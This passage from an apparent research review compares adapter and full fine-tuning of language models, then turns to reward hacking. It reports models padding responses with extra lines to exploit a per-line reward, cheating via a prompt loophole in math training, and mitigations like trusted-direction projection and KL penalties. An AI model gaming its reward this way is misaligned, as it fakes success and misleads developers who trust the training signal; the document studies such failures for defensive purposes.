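| 14 billion parameters | none | 45.8 |
| 14 billion parameters | reinforcement learning, all weights | 22.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | reinforcement learning, adapter | 46.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | distillation from a teacher model | 47.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | reinforcement learning, adapter | 52.5 |

Full fine-tuning halved the score, while the adapter left it unchanged within the error. Each figure is an average of three or four test runs. The standard deviation across runs was about 4 points for the fully tuned model, so noise in the test can't explain the drop. Full fine-tuning also raised the same model's chance of solving a problem from its training domain in one attempt by 2.1 points, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the training was modestly successful.

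Verma also compared the weights before and after training and found that, relative to their original size, the adapter moved them about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning did. This ratio reflects differences in model size and training length as well as method, because it compares a 32-billion-parameter model after 100 steps with a 14-billion-parameter model after 200. In both runs, fewer than 0.01 percent of the weights moved by more than 1 percent of their matrix's standard deviation. The fully tuned model therefore lost half its score through tiny changes to individual weights, which is further evidence that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effects.

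Verma's explanation is that thinking mode depends on the embedding and output layers. Full fine-tuning changed both, while the adapters left them unchanged. This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by copying the original layers back into the fully tuned model and seeing whether the lost ability returned.

If the explanation is right, the adapter's placement protected the model and its rank was irrelevant, so full fine-tuning with those layers frozen would have given the same protection. Verma acknowledges that the comparison changes more than one variable. For example, the 14-billion-parameter adapter model had trained for 100 steps and the fully tuned model for 200, so the fully tuned model had twice as many steps in which forgetting could occur.

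### Adapter rank and reward hacking

Few researchers have varied an adapter's rank and measured reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in it. Gernitis did so with a reward that proved easy to exploit.

In that set of runs, a separate model scored how likely each line of a solution was to be on a correct path. The training objective added up the scores of all the remaining lines, so a policy could earn more reward by writing more lines, whether or not it gave an answer. Accuracy rose to a peak of between 46 and 51 percent, then fell to about zero. Responses grew to the limit of 1,536 tokens, and the models stopped giving final answers.

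The model learned to write more lines at every rank from 1 to 256 and with full fine-tuning, so neither the rank limit nor the KL penalty prevented the failure. Writing more lines is a simple change, and a rank-1 update to each matrix was apparently enough to produce it. The failure also had a second cause. Adding up so many scores made the training signal about nine times its normal strength well before the responses reached full length, which acted like a sudden increase in the learning rate.

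The result is weaker evidence against KL penalties in general, because this penalty had an unusual form. It multiplied each token's log π − log π0 by the token's probability under the policy, which made the penalty much smaller for unlikely tokens, and it set negative values to zero. A standard penalty, or a larger β, might have slowed the collapse.

Models trained with higher-rank adapters can also hack their rewards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured reward hacking in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters trained with rank-128 adapters. The study used full fine-tuning for its smaller models, so it can't separate the effect of the adapter from that of model size.

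Restricting the directions in which weights can change seems more promising than restricting the number of directions. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompts. In ordinary training, the direction of the strongest weight change shifted more between steps 20 and 80 when the model was exploiting the loophole than when it was learning honestly. The researchers therefore tried to restrict training to directions found in honest learning.

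First they trained briefly on clean examples and found the K strongest output directions of the resulting weight change. They then replaced each gradient G in reinforcement learning with

UΛUᵀG,

where the columns of U are those K directions and Λ weights them by strength. With plain gradient steps, this is equivalent to a rank-K adapter whose B matrix is fixed in advance, so that training can change only A. The next table gives the true reward, which the researchers measured with the loophole removed. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

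| Training | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

In ordinary training, the model began exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps, even with a very small KL penalty (β = 0.001). With training restricted to five or ten trusted directions, it did not do so for about 200 steps, and with one direction it had not reached the same level of hacking after 400. The peak scores show that the restriction did not delay hacking merely by blocking learning.

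Deng and colleagues did not test random directions or an ordinary adapter of the same rank, so it is less clear whether the choice of directions or their small number made the difference. In Gernitis's experiment, a model with an ordinary rank-1 adapter hacked its reward, which suggests that low rank is not enough to prevent hacking, but the model and the exploit were different. Deng and colleagues' method also needs clean examples, and a developer who has many may not need the faulty reward.

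Gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients, only delayed the collapse in that experiment. Earlier, however, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it outperformed a KL penalty in RLHF and on mathematics, and that it kept policies from exploiting a language model that judged their answers.

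The formula for π* shows why a KL penalty may fail to stop hacking. Suppose that π0 solves a problem honestly 30 percent of the time and cheats 10 percent of the time, and that both kinds of answer receive the same reward. The best penalized policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, exp(R/β), so one in four rewarded answers is a cheat whatever the value of β. The penalty preserves the starting model's ratio of honest solutions to cheats, which is a drawback if training would otherwise have improved it.

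In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a KL penalty made hacking rarer among the rewarded answers than it was in the starting model. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

By the same arithmetic, the penalty works better when the starting model almost never cheats, because cheating then stays rare among the rewarded answers even if β is small. That may be why a light penalty worked so well in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). Without a reverse-KL term, 42 to 55 percent of responses were hacks. Adding the term cut this to at most 0.7 percent, even at a weight of 0.01, except under a prompt labelled "Pro-hack", where the rate was still 7.6 percent at that weight. Larger weights lowered that rate further, but their main effect was to reduce accuracy.
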